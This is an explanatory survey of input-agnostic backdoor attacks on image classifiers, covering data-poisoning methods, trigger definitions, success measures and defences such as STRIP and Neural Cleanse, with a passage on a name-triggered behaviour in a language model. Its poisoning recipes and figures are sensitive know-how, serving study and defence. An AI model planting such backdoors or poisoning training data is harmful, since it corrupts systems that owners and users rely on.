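# Input-agnostic backdoor attacks: threat models and what defenders assume the attacker knows

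## Backdoors, triggers and how success is measured

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in the input, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance (the target label). Many papers call a backdoor a "trojan". In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign recogniser that read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a particular sticker.

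Much of the work on backdoor attacks concerns input-agnostic triggers, which work on any input they are added to. In a face-recognition system, the trigger might be a pair of black-rimmed glasses, and the system would identify anyone wearing them as one particular employee with access to the building. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, count this property among the main strengths of backdoor attacks, but also build a detector on it, since a pattern that overrides every input behaves differently from ordinary image content. Other defences rely on the same property. Whether they work depends a good deal on what the attacker knows about them, and following that argument requires a few terms and four measures.

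### From training set to backdoor

A classifier is a function F that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each of M classes. The scores lie between zero and one and add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. The model labels x with the class that has the highest score. F's output depends on its weights, which may number in the millions. The trainer sets them using a training set of inputs with their correct labels, adjusting the weights to reduce a loss function as far as possible. The loss function measures how far the model's scores are from the correct labels. The network learns whatever regularities in the training set reduce the loss, without being given a description of what, for example, a handwritten 7 looks like. An attacker who can add a regularity to the training set can exploit this.

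Attackers usually add a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) describe this with a stamping function A, which adds the trigger to a clean input x. The attacker picks some of the training examples, replaces each input x with A(x), and changes its label to the target label t. A network F trained on the mixture should then give x its correct label and A(x) the label t.

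In the simplest case, A pastes a patch p onto the image, so A(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where the mask m is 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The trigger can also be a faint overlay on the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a cartoon of Hello Kitty into photographs of faces with A(x) = α·p + (1 − α)·x. They used a small α for the training images so that a person looking through them would be less likely to notice. In both cases, the trigger is the only thing that all the relabelled images share. Learning to associate it with t lowers the loss on all of them without raising it on the clean images, which don't contain the trigger.

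Gao and colleagues give a small example using MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their trigger is a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner, covering 1.15% of the image, and their target label is 7. They stamped the square on 600 of the 50,000 training images, relabelled those images as 7, and trained a small network on them and the clean remainder. (They give the remainder as 44,000, which does not add up; the poisoned share is 1.2% or 1.3%, depending on which figure is wrong.) The trained network classifies a clean 8 correctly but classifies the same image as a 7 when the square is added. The square has the same effect on the other digits.

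### Four measures

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It was 98.86% for the backdoored digit network and 98.62% for a network that Gao and colleagues trained without poisoned images. Two training runs without poisoned images could easily differ by that much. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label, which was 99.86% for the backdoored digit network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one of their triggers succeeded every time, and clean accuracy was 87.23%, compared with 88.27% for the clean model.

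An attacker needs both clean accuracy and attack success to be high, but the victim sees only clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues model a customer who tests a delivered network on her own clean examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. A backdoored network with high clean accuracy passes this test. For the longer journal version, *BadNets* (2019), Gu, Liu and colleagues trained 90 digit-recognition networks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. Their error rates on clean images were between 0.45% and 0.67%, against 0.5% for a baseline network without a backdoor. On triggered images, they failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. These first attacks on digit networks either turned one digit into one other or moved every digit up by one, and none sent all digits to a single label.

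A model with no backdoor can have an attack success rate above zero if the test includes images that already belong to the target class. In a ten-digit test with target 7, about a tenth of the images are sevens, and a clean network will still classify most of them as 7 when a small square is added in the corner. Papers do not always state whether they excluded such images. Including them hardly matters at rates near 100%, but it does when a defence has reduced the rate to 10 or 15% and the question is whether any of the backdoor remains. Chen and colleagues added another useful check, the success rate with a wrong key. They presented faces in glasses other than the trigger pair, excluded people who really were the target, and counted how many the system still identified as the target, which should be zero for a well-made backdoor.

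The other two measures apply to detectors, which inspect each input as it arrives and decide whether to let it through. The false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets pass. A detector normally computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold, so moving the threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other. STRIP's score, for example, measures how much the model's answer varies when other images are blended over the input. The defender can set the threshold using only clean inputs, by choosing a tolerable false rejection rate, but has no triggered inputs with which to measure the resulting false acceptance rate.

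Gao and colleagues could measure the false acceptance rate because they also played the attacker. They ran 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered digits through the detector. For the nine-pixel square, the false acceptance rate was 0.75% at a false rejection rate of 3%, 1.1% at 2%, and 1.85% at 1%, or 37 of the 2,000 triggered digits. Their abstract reports an overall false acceptance rate below 1% at a false rejection rate of 1%. This holds for their other triggers, which were all at 0% for that setting, but not for the square. A triggered input that gets past the detector does harm only if the trigger then works, so false acceptance and attack success have to be read together.

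Published evaluations of defences often omit clean accuracy. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. About 65% of those from AI venues and 80% of those from security venues reported attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. A low attack success rate alone is weak evidence for a defence, because a defence that ruins the model will also produce one.

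### Ways in

In the digit example, the attacker controls the training data, including the labels. How much else he controls depends on how he carries out the attack, and this is the main difference between the early papers.

Gu and colleagues consider a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network, so she sends her data and a description of the network to a cloud service, which returns a set of weights. A dishonest service can produce those weights however it likes, including by poisoning the data, changing the training settings or setting the weights by hand. It cannot alter the network's architecture, because the customer specified that and would notice. The same paper also considers a customer who downloads a trained network from a public repository and retrains part of it for her own task, so the backdoor has to survive the retraining. In the 2019 version, Gu and colleagues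 turned a backdoored recogniser of American road signs into one for Swedish signs by replacing its last layers and training those on clean data. On clean Swedish signs, it was slightly more accurate than an honestly trained equivalent (74.9% against 72.7%). With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the honest network. The backdoor survived in a much weaker form, which lowered accuracy but no longer forced a particular answer.

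*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) raised much the same concern about vendors who sell finished networks, so the idea was not unique to *BadNets* that year.

Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who has no access to the training process, knows neither the network's architecture nor the training data, and can only slip a few examples into the collection, as a dishonest employee on the data team might. Their face recogniser had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. About fifty poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 90% when the trigger was a pattern such as a pair of glasses. Five were enough when the attacker only wanted the system to mistake one particular photograph, or noisy versions of it, for the target. All fifty images carried the same name, and the collection held fewer than 500 images per person on average, so they may have made up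 about a tenth of what the network saw under that name. The 600 false sevens in the digit example are in roughly the same proportion to the real ones. The attack needs few images, but their share of the whole training set is a poor guide to their share of the target class.

An attacker can also start from a model that somebody else trained honestly. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who downloads a published network, alters it and republishes it. He has no access to the original training data, so he uses the network to construct synthetic inputs as a substitute, then retrains some of the layers on them, with and without the trigger. This takes minutes to hours, while the original training may have taken weeks. The altered networks, which included systems for face recognition, speech recognition and steering a car, gave the attacker's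 chosen answer on about 97% of inputs with the trigger, with 2.35% additional test errors on average.

Training is not strictly necessary either. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), edited the weights of trained networks directly and reached attack success rates of at least 96% with a loss of about three points of accuracy. A backdoor made this way need not have the side effects of poisoning that some defences look for. Other attackers have tampered with only the training code. In nearly all of these routes, the attacker changes something to install the backdoor. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) proposes an attack without this step, but says that the vast majority of published attacks still include it.

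### False labels and true ones

The poisoning described so far uses wrong labels, such as a 7 on an image of an 8, which anyone who checks the training set by eye may find. Researchers call such attacks dirty-label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the picture, and every poisoned image has the label that a human would give it.

Simply stamping the trigger on real sevens and leaving the labels alone tends to fail. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the paper by Turner and colleagues that introduced the clean-label variant, explains that a network tends not to learn the trigger if it can classify the image from its normal content. The poisoned images therefore have to be hard to classify without the trigger. The paper degrades their natural content, with small adversarial changes or a generative model, so that the trigger is easier for the network to learn but a person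 still sees the right class.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) keeps the trigger out of the training set, so the victim doesn't see it until the attacker uses it. The poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, but inside the network they produce nearly the same features as images from another class with the trigger on them. In tests on binary classifiers, a patch covering less than 2% of the image lowered accuracy from 98% to 40%. The poisoned images made up about an eighth of the target class's training data, and the trigger only had to work on one source class.

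*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) summarises clean-label attacks as needing a higher poisoning rate for a lower attack success rate. The poisoning rate is also limited, because the attacker can poison only images that truly belong to the target class. Abad and colleagues point out that in a data set of a hundred equally sized classes, this is at most 1% of the images. They nonetheless regard clean-label attacks as the more realistic threat, and they found that most defences had been tested only against dirty-label ones.

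### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that an honestly trained network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness. The attacker computes a small change to an input, often too slight for a person to see, to make the network misclassify it. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models.

Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples in that tampering lets the attacker choose the pattern. Stickers that fool an untampered road-sign recogniser need a computed design, while Gu and colleagues could use a yellow Post-it note. Earlier work on fooling face recognition needed glasses specially made for each wearer, but Chen and colleagues used glasses that could come from a shop and work for anyone who knew which pair to buy. Both kinds of attack can use a single pattern to affect many inputs. Universal adversarial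 perturbations, which Gu and colleagues mention, cause many different images to be misclassified, sometimes across networks of different design, without a planted backdoor. Gao and colleagues observe that an adversarial example is the easier choice for an attacker who wants only one particular input misread, since he does not have to tamper with the model or its training data.

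## What makes a backdoor input-agnostic

To state exactly what it means for a trigger to work on any input, as the nine-pixel square does on any digit, let f(x) be the label that the network gives x. A backdoor in f is input-agnostic if there is one stamping function A and one label t such that, for nearly every input x,

f(A(x)) = t, while f(x) is still the correct label of x.

The definition needs both halves because a network that outputs 7 for every input satisfies the first half for any A, but its owner would notice at once. Doan and colleagues write "for all" where this definition has "nearly every", and let x range over a validation set of clean examples. Real backdoors are seldom that reliable. The square, for instance, fails on 0.14% of triggered digits. A more practical version requires f(A(x)) = t with probability at least 1 − δ for a randomly chosen x, where δ is a small allowed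 failure rate. Whether a backdoor qualifies then depends on the choice of δ and on the inputs from which x is drawn.

### One trigger for every input

The claim that one trigger works on every input is much stronger than the claim that every input has some trigger that works on it. The weaker claim holds for many networks that nobody has tampered with, because an attacker can usually compute an adversarial example for any given image. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review of the field, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) note that adversarial examples usually need a different perturbation for each input, while a backdoor attacker can put the same pattern on any input.

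Some papers define backdoors as input-agnostic. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify one particular image, from a backdoor, which makes it assign the target label to any image with the patch. Gu and colleagues' broader 2017 definition requires only that the network's output on a triggered input differ from that of an honestly trained network, and it allows that output to depend on the input.

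The formula above is too broad, because A could be any function of x. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network, g, to generate a trigger specific to each image. "Run g on x and add the result" is a single function that sends nearly every x to the target label, so it satisfies the formula even though no two images carry the same trigger. The definition must therefore also require the attacker to fix what A adds before seeing x. For a patch, this means using one mask m, one pattern p and one label t for nearly every x.

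A simple test of whether a backdoor is input-agnostic is to move the trigger from one image to another and see if it still works. A pair of black-rimmed glasses used as a trigger, for example, works just as well on a different face. Nguyen and Tran designed their triggers to fail this test, so the model still classifies an image correctly when it carries another image's trigger.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) calls an attack sample-specific if and only if any two different inputs carry different triggers. Some attacks don't meet this definition but don't use the same trigger on every input either. For example, an attacker might pick one of five stickers at random for each photograph, and each sticker may be an input-agnostic trigger in its own right. *NNoculation* (2020), a paper on a defence, includes a backdoor that an image filter activates on any input.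 The filter changes different pixels by different amounts in each picture, but the attacker chose the operation in advance and applies it regardless of the picture's content, so it seems reasonable to count it as one trigger.

### Three conditions

A backdoor is usually called input-agnostic when it meets three conditions: the trigger is the same for every input, it works on inputs of every class, and it always leads to one label. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), offers a notation that helps to separate these conditions. A function S takes an input's true label y and returns the label the attacker wants the model to give when the trigger is present. The attack fails on an input when the model's answer differs from S(y).

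If S(y) = t for every y, the backdoor works on every class and leads to one label. If S(y) = y + 1, it works on every class but leads to many labels. A backdoor that affects only some classes can be written with S(y) = t for those classes and S(y) = y for the others. A alone determines whether the trigger is the same for every input.

Any one of the conditions can fail while the other two hold. In Nguyen and Tran's main experiments, the backdoor sent images of every class to a single label, but each image needed its own trigger. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a backdoor that works on only one class. A face recogniser misidentifies a crooked system administrator as the chief executive when he shows the trigger, but correctly identifies anyone else who shows it.

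A single trigger can affect every class without sending them all to one label. In the "all-to-all" attack of Gu and colleagues, a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner makes the network label each digit as the next one up. The network must still recognise the digit to do this, whereas a network with a one-label backdoor can ignore everything except the trigger. Only 0.56% of triggered images got a label other than the one the attacker intended. Gu and colleagues also trained a road-sign recogniser to give triggered signs a random wrong label, and it then classified only 1.3% of them correctly.

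### Harder cases

The table applies the three conditions to the cases that cause the most confusion. If an attack uses several triggers, the entries describe one trigger on its own.

| Case | Same trigger for every input? | Works on every class? | Leads to one label? | Input-agnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner, any digit becomes 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source-specific backdoor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
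| All-to-all backdoor (label i becomes i + 1) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Several triggers for one label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each trigger |
| One trigger per label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each trigger |
| "Universal" backdoor (a trigger for every label) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each trigger |
| Input-specific trigger | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | Yes | Mostly | Not required | No, and nobody planted it |

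An attack with several triggers still counts as input-agnostic, because the definition requires only that at least one trigger have the right properties. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) combines two rows of the table, with several target labels and several triggers for each. Any one of these triggers activates the backdoor for its label, so a defender who finds and disables one must still deal with the others. *NNoculation* describes a backdoor that activates only on a combination of triggers. If the combination is always the same, it is one trigger with several parts.

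"Universal" backdoors extend the one-trigger-per-label design to every label the model has. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) consider an attacker who poisons a data set before he knows which class he will want, so he plants a trigger for each one. They call ordinary backdoors many-to-one and their own many-to-many, because the attacker can make the model assign any input to any class by choosing the matching trigger. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) had already proposed an attacker who picks any target label when he uses the model, although Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum describe themselves as the first to study such backdoors.

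Poisoning every class separately would take hundreds of images per class, since an ordinary backdoor needs that many for its one target. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, Schneider and colleagues poisoned 2,000 images, or two per class and 0.16% of the training set. Their specially designed patch triggers succeeded 80.1% of the time on average across all target classes. With the same number of poisoned images, unrelated random patches, one for each class, succeeded 0.1% of the time, the rate expected if the network ignored the triggers. With 8,000 poisoned images, however, the random patches reached 100% and the designed ones 95.7%, so the advantage of the designed patches is that they need fewer poisoned images.

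Their abstract describes controlling models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning 0.15% of the data. The average success rate was 91.75% at 4,000 classes but fell to 47.31% at 6,000. That is far above chance, but the trigger fails about half the time, so it does not work on "nearly every" input. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the visible patterns with hard-to-see perturbations, one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and report success rates of up to 91.3% with poisoning rates as low as 0.16%.

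A universal backdoor is a large collection of input-agnostic ones. The distinction matters for defences such as Neural Cleanse, which searches a network for a suspiciously small trigger. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* says that Neural Cleanse makes two separate assumptions, that the attacker has only one target class and that at least one input-agnostic trigger leads to that class. An attacker with an input-agnostic trigger for every class satisfies the second assumption but violates the first.

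Universal adversarial perturbations come close to meeting the definition, even though no one has tampered with the model. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern v that changes a network's answer on most natural images, so that f(x + v) ≠ f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. They found such patterns for six well-known image classifiers. On images not used to compute them, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network and on how the researchers limited the pattern's size.

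The formula requires only that the label change, but in one of the networks the perturbation sent most images to a few "dominant labels". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. A network without a planted backdoor can thus already have something like an input-agnostic trigger, which the 2020 review by Gao and colleagues calls a "ghost" backdoor. According to the review, a backdoor attacker can choose the trigger pattern freely, and a planted trigger usually succeeds far more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label.

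### What the words refer to

Researchers use several names for each condition, and they use some names for more than one condition. For a trigger that is the same on every input, Li and colleagues say "sample-agnostic", Abad and colleagues also say "static", and Nguyen and Tran say "uniform". The opposite terms are "sample-specific", "input-aware" and "dynamic". "Dynamic" is ambiguous. Nguyen and Tran use it for triggers that depend on the image, but they also describe an earlier attack as "more dynamic", although it varied the trigger's pattern and position without regard to the image.

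Tang and colleagues call a backdoor "source-agnostic" when its trigger works on images from any class. Gao and colleagues use "class-agnostic" in their review. The opposite is called "source-specific", "class-specific" or "partial". In their 2025 survey, Abad and colleagues write that the trigger in a source-agnostic attack works only on samples of a specific class, then in the next sentence that it works on any sample. The first of these sentences should read "source-specific". The mistake matters when sorting attacks by these labels, because a backdoor can be both sample-agnostic and source-specific, like the one that responds only to the system administrator.

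The usual terms for the one-label condition are "all-to-one", "many-to-one" and "single-target". In the earliest paper, however, Gu and colleagues use "single-target" for an attack that makes the model classify one chosen digit as another, or stop signs as speed-limit signs. Most later authors would call that attack source-specific.

"Universal" has three meanings. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) and *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), a universal trigger is one that the attacker puts unchanged on every input. For Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a universal perturbation is a pattern that fools a network with no backdoor on most images. For Schneider and colleagues, a backdoor is universal if it can cause misclassification into every label. "Input-agnostic" has a more stable meaning. In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues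 use it for a trigger that sends any stamped image to the attacker's target class, a definition that includes all three conditions.

### Why attackers prefer it

An input-agnostic trigger lets the attacker do all his work in advance, which is especially useful with physical objects. For example, he can choose a pair of glasses as the trigger before he knows who will wear them. If the trigger depended on the exact pixels of the image, he would have to intervene between the camera and the classifier or predict the photograph in advance. Physical objects also help because they can be large and easy to see. The STRIP paper points out that a camera may not register the very small changes in some adversarial examples, while backdoor attackers generally use triggers big enough to survive changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting.

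Gu and colleagues tested this on a real stop sign. They stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They had made the training images by pasting a yellow square onto photographs, without adjusting it for the angle of the sign. A single photograph is weak evidence that the attack is reliable, but it suggests that the attacker doesn't need to reproduce the trigger exactly.

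Input-agnostic backdoors are also easier to plant. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) took two attacks with sample-specific triggers and built versions of each that used the same trigger for every image. The same-trigger versions had higher success rates at every poisoning rate tested. The paper's theoretical analysis, based on an idealised model of how networks learn, also predicts that a network will be more confident about the target label when the trigger is always the same. Nguyen and Tran saw a similar tendency when training their trigger generator, which settled on one trigger for every image unless the loss penalised similar triggers.

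Universal triggers are not always preferred. *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, which hides the backdoor in the network's design instead of its weights, found input-specific triggers more practical for this. It also gives the main argument against universal triggers, which is that existing defences detect them easily.

### A matter of degree

A backdoor may work far better on some inputs than on others, so its reported success rate depends on which inputs researchers test. Tang and colleagues showed this with GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They put the trigger on 200 images from one class, relabelled them with the target label, and trained a network on the mixture. The trigger then worked on 99.6% of images from that class, but on 54.6% of images from all classes together. They had not put the trigger on images from any other class, so the network was never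 trained either to respond to it on those images or to ignore it.

The backdoor became more general as the poisoned images came from more classes. With 200 poisoned images from each of two classes, the trigger worked on 69.6% of all images, and with 200 from each of ten classes, it worked on 95.8%. The total number of poisoned images mattered less, since 2,000 from a single class gave only 67.1%. (These figures are averages over five runs.) Poisoning images from ten of the 43 classes was thus enough to make the backdoor nearly input-agnostic.

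These results also cast some doubt on how specific the early backdoors of Gu and colleagues were. A network they trained to read triggered 1s as 5s may well have read some triggered 4s and 8s as 5s too. Their success rates would not show this, because they cover only the digit that each attack was meant to change.

An attack success rate averaged over all classes can hide a class on which the trigger never works. Suppose a test set has ten equally large classes, the researchers leave out images of the target class, and the trigger works on every image in eight of the remaining nine classes but on none in the ninth. The attack success rate is 89%, the same as for a backdoor that fails on one image in nine at random, whatever the class. Only separate success rates for each class would show which of the two backdoors a network has.

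## How one trigger overrides any input

A trigger can override any input because relying on it is the easiest way for the network to fit the relabelled images, which have nothing else in common. The digit network could instead memorise its 600 stamped images individually, but changing the weights so that one particular 8 is classified as a 7 is likely to affect how the network classifies similar clean 8s. Learning the square is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a simple cue that happens to predict the label and ignores the content a person would use. The shortcut can also work on classes that never carried the trigger in training, as it did in Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign network.

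The square also has to be a strong cue. A stamped 8 still looks like an 8, and the network learns from clean images to give such pictures a high score for 8. The loss on the stamped image stays high until the score for 7 exceeds the score for 8, so training keeps raising the square's contribution to the score for 7 until it outweighs even a very clear 8. After that, the loss can't fall much further, so training does little to make the square's effect any stronger.

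Clean images matter too, because if every training image carried the square and the label 7, the network could fit them all by always answering 7. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a more surprising effect of clean data in a language model. One model wrote number sequences for a user called Michael under an instruction to answer in German, and for other users without that instruction. A second model trained only on Michael's sequences kept answering in English. When the other users' sequences were added to the training data, it answered in German if the prompt contained the name Michael and in English if it contained another name. If clean data only prevented the shortcut of always giving the same response, training on Michael's sequences alone should have made the model answer everyone in German. In this case, the contrast with clean examples seems to have made the behaviour learnable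 at all.

### A worked example

A linear classifier with two classes shows how strong a trigger has to be. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, with no constant (or "bias") term, to give a score s(x) = w·x. It chooses the target label when the score is above zero. Suppose that clean inputs score between −8 and +8, and that stamping an image adds a fixed pattern p to it. Then

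s(x + p) = w·x + w·p = s(x) + T,

where T = w·p is the same for every image. The lowest possible score for a stamped input is −8 + T, so every stamped input reaches the target label if T exceeds 8.

Now blend the stamped image equally with another clean image, x′. The score becomes

½s(x) + ½s(x′) + ½T.

Blending halves the trigger's contribution, T, but the second image replaces the opposing content that the first one loses. In the worst case, both images score −8 without the trigger, so the blend scores −8 + T/2. The prediction therefore stays the same under every blend only if T exceeds 16.

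With T = 10, the trigger works on every stamped image, and the lowest stamped score is +2. But the worst blend scores −3. If the stamped image had a clean score of −8, the trigger fails when the other image scores below −2. If its clean score was −2 or higher, the trigger works in every blend. If clean scores were spread evenly between −8 and +8, the trigger would fail for about 7% of random pairs. T has to be larger when the stamped image makes up less of the blend, and it has to exceed 32 when the stamped image makes up only a quarter.

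A trigger can thus work on every input and still fail when the input is strongly disturbed. An attack success rate of 100% shows that T is above 8, but it doesn't distinguish T = 10 from T = 20. Detectors that blend images, such as STRIP, need the larger margin that T = 20 gives.

### What determines the trigger's strength

Training determines T, which the example takes as given. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated its size for a linear classifier trained on two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts them by a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. While π is small, the classifier's weight in the trigger's direction grows in proportion to πα. A triggered input moves a distance α in that direction, so T grows in proportion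 to πα². An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to produce the same T. Clean accuracy hardly changes because the drop is proportional to π².

In this model, attack success levels off below 100% however strong the trigger is. If a clean classifier would be right 93% of the time, the limit is about 98.5%. The limit exists because training with squared loss moves the average score of poisoned inputs only to a fixed value, and differences in content still leave some of them on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Training with a loss that keeps rewarding higher scores may not impose the same limit.

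*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) analysed a different linear classifier, logistic regression, and found a similar quantity, the number of poisoned images times the square of the trigger's size. As this product grows, an adversarial change computed against the backdoored model points increasingly along the trigger. The paper concludes that the change and the trigger are "very similar", but its theorem never guarantees that more than about 38% of the change's length lies along the trigger, however large the product becomes.

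The trigger's direction matters as well as its size. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that, for a class of linear models, the most damaging trigger lies in the direction in which the data vary least. The nine-pixel square is close to this ideal because the corners of digit images are almost always blank. Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger is more efficient in a direction of large variation, but their formula implies the opposite, in agreement with Flynn and colleagues.

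Flynn and colleagues also varied the strength of the trigger in the training data while keeping the test trigger fixed. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose and then fell. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a widely used image network. The linear example suggests that attack success falls because a model can fit images poisoned with a very strong trigger using only a small weight, so a weaker trigger at test time has little effect.

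### What trained networks do with a trigger

Doan and colleagues plotted the outputs of the last fully connected layer in networks trained on CIFAR-10 to see the trigger's effect. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar points together. A clean network and a backdoored one had similar features on clean images, which fits their equal accuracy. Adding the trigger shifted the backdoored network's features and made it predict the target label. They call this shift a "bias", although it corresponds to T in the linear example, not the constant term. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plot can show that the features shifted but not how much smaller the shift could be before the network's prediction changed.

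A trigger can change the output without erasing the network's information about the rest of the image. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks six attacks through training. When 10% of the images carried a patch trigger, the poisoned images soon formed their own cluster, which later split into smaller clusters according to their original content. The paper also estimates that the last hidden layer kept more information about poisoned images than about clean ones. The network still represented the original content but gave the target label anyway, much as a large T outweighs a negative score.

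When the trigger was blended over the whole picture, the estimated information instead fell almost to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network had discarded the weakened content and kept only the trigger. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, poisoned and clean images stayed mixed early in training and separated later. Apparently, a network can reach the same target label either because the trigger outweighs the content or because the network ignores the content.

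These cluster plots call for some caution. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also plotted patch-poisoned CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-18. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated cluster when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, but were heavily mixed with clean images when it had started from random weights. Liu and colleagues added noise inside their networks to make the information estimates meaningful, which may explain some of the disagreement.

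### The trigger as a strong feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) treats a trigger as one feature of the data among many. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing cat ears or a red square. The paper defines a feature's strength as the effect of adding one more training example that has it. If g(k) is the model's average output on images with the feature after training on k other images that have it, the strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k). The output is the margin, which measures how clearly the model favours an image's given label.

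In one experiment, researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed their labels to a target label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more of these poisoned images a model was trained on, the more clearly it gave the target label to other images with the square. Its output on clean images did not change.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in a poisoned training set. As an indirect check, they tested in eight settings whether their estimates of the trigger's strength were higher for poisoned images than for clean ones. In seven settings, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, where 5% of the images carried the trigger and a false label, the figure was 60.9%. The models were trained on half of that data set,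 which already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was essentially zero. When the models were trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99.3%.

A strong feature in this sense is one that the model learns from few examples, and it need not dominate an image. In a clean-label attack on 1.5% of the training data, the check succeeded 99.9% of the time, which shows that the trigger had a measurable effect on the model. Yet the model still classified 75.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 86.9% of clean ones, so the image's ordinary content usually determined the prediction.

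Ordinary features can also act as triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto training photographs of cats, without changing the labels, and the resulting model tended to classify images as cats when they added a hat. A tennis ball had a similar effect in an ImageNet model that had not been poisoned. They use these cases to argue that every defence needs assumptions about the data or the attack.

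*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes natural triggers of the same kind in models that classify computer code. The researchers reconstructed triggers and then removed individual tokens (the short pieces of text the models read). Removing tokens that were unusually common under one label weakened the triggers far more than removing others. Because removing these tokens eliminated much of the effect, the result is better evidence of a shortcut than a correlation alone.

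### How quickly a network learns the trigger

If the trigger is the easiest rule to learn, the network should fit the poisoned images early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested this with nine attacks. In every case, the training loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). The loss on poisoned images fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates, and somewhat more slowly for two attacks that worked on the network's internal features. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) still lists the early fall in loss among the main signs that defences look for during training.

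Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients, which give the direction and size of each example's push on the weights. Stamped images share a pattern and a label, so their pushes add up, while the pushes from clean images partly cancel because those images are more varied. To see which part of a network learned the backdoor, they built one with a normal deep route and a two-layer shortcut, and averaged the two outputs. In the first epochs, the shortcut had the higher attack success rate and the deep route had the higher clean accuracy.

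At the start of training, the gradients at the outputs of the two routes were about equal. Within six epochs, the gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times larger at the shortcut's output than at the deep route's for a patch trigger, and more than 1,000 times larger for two clean-label attacks. On clean images the ratio stayed near one. But Zhu and colleagues had given the shortcut an attention mechanism that emphasises striking parts of an image, so a plain shallow network might show a smaller difference. The separation is also temporary, because the deep route eventually learns the trigger too unless further measures are taken.

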